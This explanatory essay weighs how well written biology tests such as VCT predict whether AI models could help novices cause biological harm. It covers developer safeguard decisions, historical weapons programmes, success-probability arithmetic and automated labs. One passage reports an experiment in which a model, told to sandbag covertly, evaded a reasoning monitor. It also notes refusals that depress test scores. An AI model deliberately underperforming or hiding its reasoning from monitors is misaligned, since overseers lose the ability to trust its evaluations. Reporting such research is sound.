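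OpenAI got similar results when seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The experts thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields the most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. They thought undergraduates would still need practical skills. They also found errors in its advice that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

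SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* also offers a guess that if AI ever contributes to a biological attack, the first attackers will probably be people who were already almost capable of one and needed a little extra help. Together, these points make the argument about test scores stronger for people with some training than for the complete novices it is usually about. They also make SecureBio's first claim, about how quickly beginners learn, less important than the essay on tacit knowledge implies.

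### Where test results rank as evidence

Critics say that researchers should study people in laboratories if those people are the concern. SecureBio agrees that this would be better evidence. It ranks the types of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, controlled trials that measure whether people do better with a model, and actual incidents or near misses. Even an incident might be less conclusive than expected, because investigators would have to work out whether the attacker could have succeeded without AI.

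Much of the case for tests is that they cost less than laboratory trials. A test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again on each new model. A properly sized laboratory trial costs millions, and companies may have replaced the models in it by the time it ends. SecureBio compares tests to experiments on cells in drug development, which researchers use because they can't run a clinical trial for every compound.

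SecureBio acknowledges that scores can be too high or too low. Leaked answers and patterns that give away the right answer inflate them. Scores may be too low because the tester used poor prompts, or because the model recognised the test and hid what it could do. It is also unclear how a score relates to the potential for harm. Above some threshold, a small gain might make a model suddenly much more useful, as happened with programming assistants, and it may be impossible to say in advance where that threshold is.

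The ranking is reasonable, but it supports the warning less than it first appears to. A VCT score is a test result, so it belongs on the second level. The claim that the score means a novice could get further at the bench is an inference from that result, and it rests on first-level arguments about learning times and written cases like the ones above. Measuring the score well doesn't make those arguments stronger.

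SecureBio proposes that researchers who run a laboratory trial keep the participants' conversations with the model, find the points where its advice helped or misled them, and match those points to test questions on the same skill. If scores on those questions rise and fall with participants' success, the questions become a cheap substitute for the trial. SecureBio calls them "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection. Until somebody finds such questions, a high VCT score is a reason to suspect uplift but doesn't measure its size.

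AI Frontiers argues that companies should act on suspicion anyway, because building safeguards takes months and people are already using the model during that time. SecureBio adds that wrongly calling a dangerous model safe would be far worse than wrongly calling a safe one dangerous. Developers have found this part of the case most persuasive.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related help. Anthropic requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

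Anthropic's policy requires the protections unless the company has established that a model is far enough below this threshold. Anthropic explained in the announcement that it could no longer do that for Opus 4, though it had not decided that the model met the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites clearly better performance than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and reports from outside testers that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from anything they had tried.

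The written tests contributed surprisingly little to the decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections. According to its system card, the safety document that accompanied the release, Anthropic had set its VCT threshold at the virologists' score of 22.1%. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that threshold, yet Anthropic had released it under the ordinary protections. If beating virologists on VCT had been enough to require the stricter ones, Sonnet 3.7 would have had them too.

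Results on other written tests were mixed. Opus 4 reached or exceeded the human baseline on three of the four LAB-Bench sets that Anthropic used, including ProtocolQA, but it was well below the baseline on FigQA and so did not meet the threshold, which required all four. On a set of 33 specialist knowledge questions, it beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far from the 27 that would have counted as a warning. Anthropic considered the grading of that set unreliable.

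A trial with people carried more weight. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical biological attack, and specialists graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, 2.53 times as much. The equivalent ratio for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the first threshold, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible, because 2.53 and 2.8 are hard to tell apart with so few people per group. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures, and Anthropic noted that a written exercise is a much weaker proxy than real work, partly because real work requires tacit knowledge. The experts it surveyed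 generally called tacit knowledge an important barrier, though some thought people overstate it.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent. It treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

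On SecureBio's 350 private virology troubleshooting questions, OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent scored no better than earlier models, but all of them, even GPT-4o, scored above the human average. On the Gryphon troubleshooting questions, every model scored higher than the expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the experts' consensus score.

SecureBio also gave the agent 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the agent got them wrong too. It did better on ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature, answering four while o3 averaged one and a half. The agent was clearly better at finding obscure papers. It also scored highest of the models OpenAI tested on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, though still below the median scientist, so it may have become somewhat better at diagnosing failures in common protocols.

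OpenAI made the decision because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better. The company thought these small steps would eventually take a model past the threshold, even if no single step looked important. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before. It also means that no particular test result triggered the decision. The troubleshooting scores were among the evaluations that informed it, but OpenAI didn't single them out.

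### The models of 2026

OpenAI began treating models as High in biology as a precaution, and the practice has become routine. It later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, and in May 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its quick-answer models to get this label.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, puts the model at a level called CB-1, which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Previously, Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule this out. The card also puts the model below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, though Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about that. Anthropic reached the same two judgements three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

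MCNAIR points out in a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision that Anthropic now assumes models can help people with basic training, so its assessment concentrates on whether a model can substitute for expert researchers. VCT is of little use for judging that, because Claude passed the test's expert baseline before Opus 4 came out.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, Anthropic had expert teams work on research problems with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the system card, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", particularly about which technical details mattered most.

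A written troubleshooting question demands less of that same ability because the question writer has already chosen the details. Designing new research is much harder than working out why a flask went cloudy, so the result doesn't show that the model would fail to help a student. But it is a reason not to treat a high VCT score as proof of expert judgement in general.

The safeguards hinder ordinary biologists. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms, much as AI Frontiers had recommended in 2025. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable, which blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 had. Anthropic says the safeguards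 are as robust as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks did not reduce the risk of misuse.

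## The case that hands-on skill is the barrier and written tests miss it

Sceptics answer the warning by noting that instructions for most laboratory techniques have been public for decades. Governments that tried to make biological weapons had instructions, money, buildings and trained scientists, yet most failed or took many years. Sceptics conclude that something other than information must have been scarce. Written tests measure information, so a model's gains on them are poor evidence that it could help anyone cause harm.

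Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has made this argument for more than a decade. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined the large American and Soviet programmes and some smaller ones, including South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. She found that a programme could gather the right information and expertise and still fail, because success also depended on how it organised and managed its people. Secrecy made organising and managing them harder, because people in a hidden programme can't freely share what they know.

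### What was missing at Stepnogorsk

One of her main examples is a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent the factory detailed protocols and samples, but the staff could not produce it. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the factory needed five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site's equipment, conditions and expertise took another three years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original design.

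This is good evidence that a protocol can't replace the people who wrote it. The factory's staff were professionals and had the institute's own documents rather than a published summary. A novice with a chatbot would start with much less skill and information.

Stepnogorsk is weaker evidence about manual skill. The visitors may have passed on techniques that nobody can put into words, or they may have explained steps that the protocol's writers thought too obvious to mention. Such unstated steps are weak tacit knowledge, which a model might supply. Spending three years adapting a process to a new site also sounds much like troubleshooting, which some written tests at least try to measure. And because Stepnogorsk was a factory, part of the difficulty may have come from its size.

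Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, examined the same Soviet work in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), alongside the mobile weapons laboratories that the United States thought Iraq had and two experiments in synthetic genomics. She focused on the people who assess threats, and argued that social factors in laboratories, organisations and politics have shaped American assessments since the 1990s.

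More recently, Vogel warned in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI systems work with information that people can quantify or write down, and so can't evaluate the tacit side of weapons work. She was discussing governments that use AI to look for hidden programmes, but people who test chatbots on biology can easily make the same mistake. If they can only score written answers, they may start to treat those answers as what matters. Vogel thinks AI could become a concern for weapons development, though she calls that possibility distant.

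### Poor skill, poor management or little interest

Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, but its attempted biological attack harmed nobody. Olvera says the attack failed because the cult's experts, though qualified, had never done these particular tasks and so couldn't tell that steps which looked right on paper had gone wrong.

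The cult's failure is less striking than its wealth makes it seem. Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on weapons programmes estimates that the cult spent about $10 million on biological weapons over six years, roughly 1% of the fortune that Olvera mentions. A reader who replied to Olvera called the episode "freakish incompetence" and doubted that other groups would repeat it. The reader also pointed to a less ambitious but relatively successful attack by another sect in 1984.

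Poor planning may explain some of the cult's record. Its members managed the laboratory work for their 1995 chemical attack in Tokyo, but the attack killed far fewer people than it might have. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, blames the way the cult planned the release.

If planning was the weak point, the case is awkward for sceptics to cite, because a language model can draw up a schedule or list what might go wrong even though it can't hold a pipette. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that people understand this operational side less well than the laboratory side. Biology tests may therefore leave out planning, which models do well, along with the manual work they can't do.

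A model can fix a bad plan more easily than it can remove the organisational barrier Ouagrham-Gormley describes. In her account, people learn from each other by working side by side for a long time, often without noticing what they have picked up, and covert programmes tend to use a management style that prevents this. A model might let a small group do without some specialists, which would make secrecy easier, but it wouldn't give the remaining members experience of making something work together.

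Cross and Carus, two specialists in the history of biological weapons, explain the record differently in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. They count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed effective weapons. Cross and Carus think states lacked interest mainly because the weapons had little military use, and less because of international norms against them.

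On this reading, many of the failures are poor evidence of difficulty, because a small programme with little government support doesn't show what a determined group could do. The Soviet programme was the main exception. It employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Although it was slow and wasteful, it wasn't a failure, because according to Cross and Carus it probably did develop effective munitions. The claim that well-funded programmes failed therefore rests on rather few cases. Cross and Carus don't endorse the warning, though. They cite Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel with approval and call AI's effect on novices and people of intermediate skill "untested and unproven".

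The rarity of attacks is even weaker support for the sceptics. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, as Transformer notes, and almost none of the recipients have ever wanted to use their knowledge to hurt anyone. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the first essay in Olvera's series, also considers costs and benefits in explaining why attacks are so rare. If most people with the skill have no motive to attack, the rarity of attacks can't show that lack of skill stops the few people with a motive.

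History supports the claim that documents are not enough, even for trained staff, but it doesn't establish that what they lacked was manual skill. Aum Shinrikyo and Stepnogorsk could plausibly have lacked something else.

### Whether written tests measure only information

The sceptics' last premise fits some tests much better than others. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and a model can pass it without any practical judgement. Olvera counts SecureBio's virology test among a handful of efforts to go beyond textbook knowledge, but leaves open whether it captures enough of what practitioners know. Both sides should worry about her further point that evaluators who look only at knowledge already written down will get no warning when AI tools start to acquire tacit knowledge.

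Ouagrham-Gormley adds that even an error-free protocol has to be adapted to work in a new place, because the water, equipment and people differ. In the flask example, two students could follow the same instructions equally well and get different results because one incubator runs half a degree hot. A test question can't cover this because its writer has never seen the incubator.

But that kind of knowledge is local rather than tacit. Someone has to take a measurement to get it, and anyone can then write it down. A model has no way to detect that the incubator runs hot, but it can suggest putting a thermometer inside. A written test could measure fairly well whether the model suggests this when the student has only said that the cells look unhealthy.

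### Information as one stage of several

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* without relying much on old weapons programmes. The thirteen researchers come from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral AI. They describe biological misuse as a chain that starts with a harmful intention and continues through an idea, the relevant data, physical work and release. Access to information usually comes early in this chain, and the harm comes at the end. They knew of no study that had measured how a model's help with information affects the later stages.

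Their review covers four early studies of whether models helped people plan an attack. One was the classroom exercise that had no comparison group. RAND gave 45 people either the internet alone or the internet and a model, and found no significant difference between the plans they wrote. OpenAI's larger study, of 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, also found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3, but didn't say how many people took part or whether the result was significant. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that helped OpenAI build its private test, was involved in three of the four studies, so they were less independent than they look.

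Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully raise the risk, but this conclusion has not held up well. The studies used GPT-4 and Claude 3-generation models, and a non-significant result from a few dozen people does not rule out a moderate effect. By the time the paper appeared in June 2025, Anthropic had already reported a much larger benefit from Claude Opus 4 in its planning exercise.

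Peppin and colleagues' point about the chain has held up better, because the Opus 4 exercise was also about written plans and did not examine the later stages. They want researchers to study the whole chain, including the materials, specialised skills and facilities each stage requires, using proper comparison groups and realistic tasks. They also say that reading their findings as dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

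They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Jia and colleagues' count of biology graduates is much larger because it covers people with a foundation in biology, whether or not they could do the work now. The smaller number is reassuring about the present, but a model that helped graduates become able to do the work could greatly enlarge the group.

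### Seven steps at fifty per cent

Olvera turns the chain into arithmetic. In her third essay, Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that language models help with research and planning, but thinks they substantially help with only one of the difficult steps that follow. The others are physical. She then supposes that a project has seven steps, that each has a 50% chance of working, and that all of them must work. The chance of finishing is

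0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%

If a model made one of those steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would only double, to 1.6%. If it raised three steps to 90% each, the overall chance would still be under 5%. Olvera therefore thinks that help with a few steps leaves an unskilled person's chances extremely low.

The seven steps and the 50% are illustrations, not measurements. The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step, which isn't how anybody does biology. Suppose that a person can try each step *r* times and that the tries are independent. With three tries, a step fails only if all three fail, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, so it succeeds 87.5% of the time. For *n* steps, each with a chance *p* of working on a single try, the chance of finishing is

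(1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ)ⁿ

| Tries at each step | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all seven succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 75% | 13% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 39% |
| 5 | 97% | 80% |

Two extra tries per step raise the chance of success about fiftyfold, much more than making any single step certain to succeed. The low chance of success in Olvera's example therefore comes mostly from the assumption that nobody gets a second attempt.

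However, the table assumes that a person can repeat a failed step without losing the results of earlier ones. A student who spoils a flask of cells can start another from a frozen stock if the laboratory has one, but otherwise has to begin again. If every failure sends the person back to step one, someone with three tries at the whole project succeeds about 2.3% of the time, compared with 39% for someone with three tries at each step.

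Much of Olvera's essay describes conditions that push real projects towards the lower figure. Biological materials spoil, sometimes faster than published rates, so the product of an earlier step may go bad while the person repeats a later one. Checking a sample can contaminate it, but a person who skips the check may not discover a failure until three steps later, when it is hard to know which step to repeat. Equipment also breaks or drifts out of calibration, and somebody working in secret can't simply call a technician. These problems take time and money to fix, which limits the number of tries.

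Olvera also cites a trial in which fewer than 8% of novices completed a basic laboratory workflow, so her claim that beginners have low odds of success rests on trial data as well as her calculations.

### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the chances also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. But the same person does several steps, and someone who is careful at one is likely to be careful at the others.

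Suppose that 10 people in a group of 100 are experienced and get each step right 95% of the time, while the other 90 manage 45%. The average is still 50% per step. With one try at each step, about 70% of the experienced people would finish all seven, compared with 0.4% of the others. About seven of the 100 people would succeed, whereas Olvera's calculation predicts fewer than one. Nearly all of them would be experienced, which fits the view that people with some training are the group to worry about.

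The same dependence makes retries less useful than the table suggests. If a student contaminates a flask because a sleeve keeps passing over it, the next flask will probably be contaminated the same way. Suppose the first try at each step works half the time, but the second works only 20% of the time because people repeat their mistakes. With two tries, each step succeeds 60% of the time and all seven succeed 2.8% of the time. If somebody correctly diagnoses each mistake, so that the second try works 80% of the time, each step succeeds 90% of the time and all seven succeed 48% of the time.

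These figures are invented, like Olvera's, but they show how much a good diagnosis can help when a project has many steps. Troubleshooting tests are meant to measure that ability. The chain of steps is therefore a good reason to discount recall scores, since knowing one more fact improves one step at most, but a much weaker reason to discount troubleshooting scores.

A good diagnosis helps only someone who has noticed the failure and can carry out the remedy, and Olvera doubts that a novice could reliably do either. She is probably right about remedies that require harder manual techniques, but most people could follow advice such as keeping their sleeve away from the flask.

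### Letting machines do the handling

If manual skill is the barrier, a laboratory robot might remove it. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots carried them out. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which takes the protein-making machinery out of cells and runs it in a mixture of chemicals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, GPT-5 wrote each design as a digital file, software checked that the robots could physically run it, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next round.

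Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures. The cost of the protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, about 40% below the best previous result, which researchers at Northwestern University had published the year before. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws. One contained only two sugars because of a unit conversion error.

The project counts against the strongest versions of the sceptical view. Nobody needed skill at pipetting, because robots moved the liquids. The system could also make thousands of attempts and get a measurement back each time, so it could retry easily in a way that a person working alone cannot. GPT-5 evidently could learn to some extent from its own failed experiments, an ability that no written test measures.

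But the task suited a machine unusually well. A cell-free reaction contains no living cells, so nobody had to keep a culture healthy for weeks. The test protein is fluorescent, so an instrument can measure it easily, and a failed mixture used up only one well on a plate. When the team tried twelve other proteins, it could detect only six by a common method.

People also did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. Early on, repeats of the same reaction on the same plate sometimes differed by more than 40%, too much to tell reliably which mixtures were better. Ginkgo's staff adjusted the concentrations and stock solutions by hand until the typical difference was 17%. The robots' experiments depended on this work, which is the sort Olvera and Ouagrham-Gormley have in mind.

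GPT-5's share of the saving is also hard to determine. The biggest improvement began in the third round, when the model gained access to the internet, data analysis software and the Northwestern paper. The team improved two of the main ingredients at the same time, so The Decoder warns against crediting the gain to any one change.

Novices don't have a professional laboratory with expert staff, as Ginkgo does. Olvera says that such automated systems suit particular projects and that experts must calibrate them again for each new workflow. Even so, the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected that general-purpose robots could eventually make laboratory expertise much easier to transfer.

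A person without a robot might still rent time on someone else's. Vogel notes that some analysts worry about automated laboratories that take remote orders, and Peppin and colleagues found no public experiments on that risk. Olvera expects legitimate laboratories to refuse dangerous work, assuming proper regulation, but she adds that the rules aren't in place yet. A customer's main obstacle would be the laboratory's checks on its orders rather than a lack of manual skill.

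## The case that low scores reassure and high scores settle little

A model that does badly on biology tests probably can't help a novice much, but one that does well may or may not be able to. Ho and Berg reached this view in June 2025 after reviewing how eight developers test for biological misuse risk, and they call high scores "highly ambiguous".

Ho and Berg agree with the sceptics that question sets nearly always miss some of the complexity of real work, and that developers' tests barely measure manual skill or access to a laboratory. But they think some sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists who discuss the risks don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also concede that the warning is especially credible when models outscore virologists on VCT. On balance, they think the tests make it plausible that models can help amateurs cause harm, but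 aren't strong evidence that they can.

### A necessary condition and a sufficient one

In the flask example, a model that can't work out why one student's cultures keep turning cloudy can't help that student troubleshoot, whatever else it can do. Working out the cause is necessary but not sufficient, because the student also has to describe the problem properly, believe the advice and handle the next flask differently.

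A model could fail most of VCT and still give a beginner good advice about common mistakes, so the knowledge that VCT covers isn't strictly necessary for giving useful help. A low score could therefore create the false reassurance that Brent and McKelvey worry about. Failure on an easy test is more reassuring, because a model that doesn't know what cloudy medium means is very unlikely to diagnose anything harder.

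### The asymmetry in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the asymmetry could be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being able to give dangerous help before any testing. If it can, it has a 95% chance of scoring high. If it can't, it still has a 60% chance, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through the work.

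Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 95 of those score high. The other 900 are harmless, but 540 of them score high too. So 635 models get a high score and only 95 of them are dangerous:

P(dangerous | high score) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.095 / 0.635 ≈ 15%

For a low score, the sum uses the 5% of dangerous models and the 40% of harmless ones that do badly:

P(dangerous | low score) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.005 / 0.365 ≈ 1%

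The high score raises the estimated risk by half, while the low score cuts it to about a seventh. The high score has such a small effect because most harmless models score high too. It would have a larger effect on a more practical test, such as having the model coach an inexperienced person through a month of cell culture, because far fewer harmless models would manage that.

| Invented test | Chance of a high score if dangerous | Chance of a high score if harmless | Risk after a high score | Risk after a low score |
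|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 99% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| Original example | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| More practical | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.7% |
| Very hard | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |

A high score on the very hard test is the strongest evidence that a model is dangerous, but some dangerous models fail it, so a low score is less reassuring than one on the original test. Ideally, a developer would run both an easy test that dangerous models almost never fail and a hard test that harmless models almost never pass.

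Running more tests of the same kind adds less evidence than running independent tests would, because a model that does well on one written biology test tends to do well on the next, whether or not it can help a novice. High scores on three independent tests like the original would raise the estimated risk to 31%, but with overlapping tests the estimate would probably stay much closer to 15%.

### Low scores that don't reassure

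The calculation assumes that a dangerous model's score reflects its ability, but many models refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal normally earns no marks. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests, yet did better than an unreleased model on the questions they answered.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deals with refusals by also reporting a score that counts them as correct answers. On the Gryphon test, which has 60 questions with four options each, Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 80%. Those scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. To reach the threshold, Astra would have needed to get ten of those 16 right. That seems likely, since it was right on most of the questions it did answer, but the test can't confirm it.

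A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

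Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that models hide their biological knowledge without being told to. But the possibility that they might makes low scores less reassuring. If dangerous models in the original example had a 30% chance of a low score instead of 5%, a low score would reduce the risk only from 10% to about 8%.

### What developers test and publish

Ho and Berg counted how many of each developer's biology evaluations were benchmarks, which they defined as closed-ended questions with automatic grading. Benchmarks made up four of ten evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had run biology evaluations.

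The evaluations that weren't public benchmarks were hard to interpret. Ho and Berg pointed out that in the planning exercise for Opus 4, the internet-only group averaged 25%, so reaching Anthropic's fivefold threshold for significant risk would have taken a score of 125%. Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could go above 100%, though publishing the maximum would hardly have helped anyone build a weapon. If scores were capped at 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold, and no model could have crossed the threshold.

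Trials with people were rare. Of the seven developers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic reported one, the written planning exercise. A month later, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, on the grounds that developers often published too little for outsiders to judge the quality of their tests.

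According to *BioTIER* (2026), most leading AI companies now run their own biosecurity evaluations. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that all the leading developers, including Meta and xAI, have cited its tests in model cards or risk frameworks, although a company can cite a test in a framework without having run it. In February 2026, Anthropic listed automated tests and two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, along with sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model.

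OpenAI has also become more open about its thresholds. In 2025, Ho and Berg found that none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave a clear risk threshold for any individual test. OpenAI now has one for each of the four tests it uses to judge whether Astra could help novices. But the mix of tests has barely changed. All four are written question sets and two are multiple choice, so the share that Ho and Berg would count as benchmarks is still half. OpenAI also considers expert testing and earlier wet-lab studies.

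### From a score to an estimate of harm

More detail about a test makes its score easier to interpret, but doesn't turn the score into an estimate of risk. Turner (2026) reviews a large literature on the gap between scores and risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. Turner has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence and is now at the University of Virginia. The problem extends beyond biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 tests and found that researchers often treat a proxy as if it were the outcome. For example, halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does.

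A VCT score is a proxy for the quality of the model's advice, which is a proxy for whether a novice succeeds, which is in turn a proxy for whether anyone with that ability tries to hurt people. SecureBio calls the link between scores and real-world risk an open question.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, covers only epidemics that a lone attacker or a very small group causes with an engineered virus. Righetti estimates how many people could make such a virus without being stopped, how many of them would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

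He then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds: a randomised trial finds that AI help lets an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees make such a virus, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Without further safeguards, the chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

In this scenario, the number of capable people grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti thinks people with less training are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. He still doubles his estimate of the share of science graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, which fits Sandbrink's concern that an assistant could encourage more attempts.

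Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the two ranges overlap. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his work and gave somewhat lower central estimates, of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their rough agreement with him is mildly encouraging, but they may have anchored on his figures.

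However, the estimate starts from a laboratory trial result, not a test score. Someone who accepted all its numbers would still need to know what VCT score, if any, corresponds to an extra 10% of graduates succeeding. Righetti shows why the answer would matter a great deal, but a written test can't provide it.

### The missing stopping rule

The main objection to the middle view is that if high scores are always ambiguous and every new model gets them, no test result would ever give a developer reason to stop. Companies' recent decisions lend this objection some support. Astra exceeded three of OpenAI's four thresholds for helping novices, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because they may be saturated. In a test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation.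 Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to be saturated.

Either decision is reasonable on its own, but a developer that sets aside each test once its models pass it may never get a result it has to act on. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy that has relied less on fixed thresholds and more on overall judgement since February 2026.

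An ambiguous result can still justify action, depending on how burdensome the action is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the risk that the model is dangerous is above 5%. In the original example, the risk is 15% after a high score and about 1% after a low one, so the developer should add safeguards unless the model scores low. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 4, and Ho and Berg thought it was largely justified.

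The objection is stronger for more drastic steps. If withholding the model altogether means a loss of 10 units, it is worthwhile only when the estimated risk exceeds 50%. No score on the original test can raise the estimate that far, but a high score on the very hard test raises it to 57%. A developer that relies on easy tests will therefore have grounds for precautions but never for more drastic steps.

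The natural response to high scores is to build harder tests, and there seems to be room for them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from patterns of right and wrong answers. It found that many biology questions no longer provide information about current models, but that a set of hard ones still distinguishes between them. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. This suggests that harder tests can still be informative, but that the next set may not stay informative for long.

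Physical trials are less likely to have that problem, and SecureBio itself ranks them above tests of models as evidence. Ho and Berg suggest running them at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, rather than for every new model. They also warn that an easy task or a ready-equipped laboratory would exaggerate the danger, while a short trial with less determined participants would understate it.

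A trial could also show that a developer has been too cautious. OpenAI says further wet-lab studies may change its decision to treat Astra as High in biology. To use a trial as a stopping rule, a developer would have to say beforehand which result would make it stop. One candidate is Righetti's threshold. He estimates that about 1% of science graduates could make such a virus today, so the threshold would be a rise from 1% to 11%. A trial with roughly 100 people in each group, using a harmless task of similar difficulty, would usually detect a rise of that size.

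## Whether troubleshooting and image scores rose more slowly than recall scores

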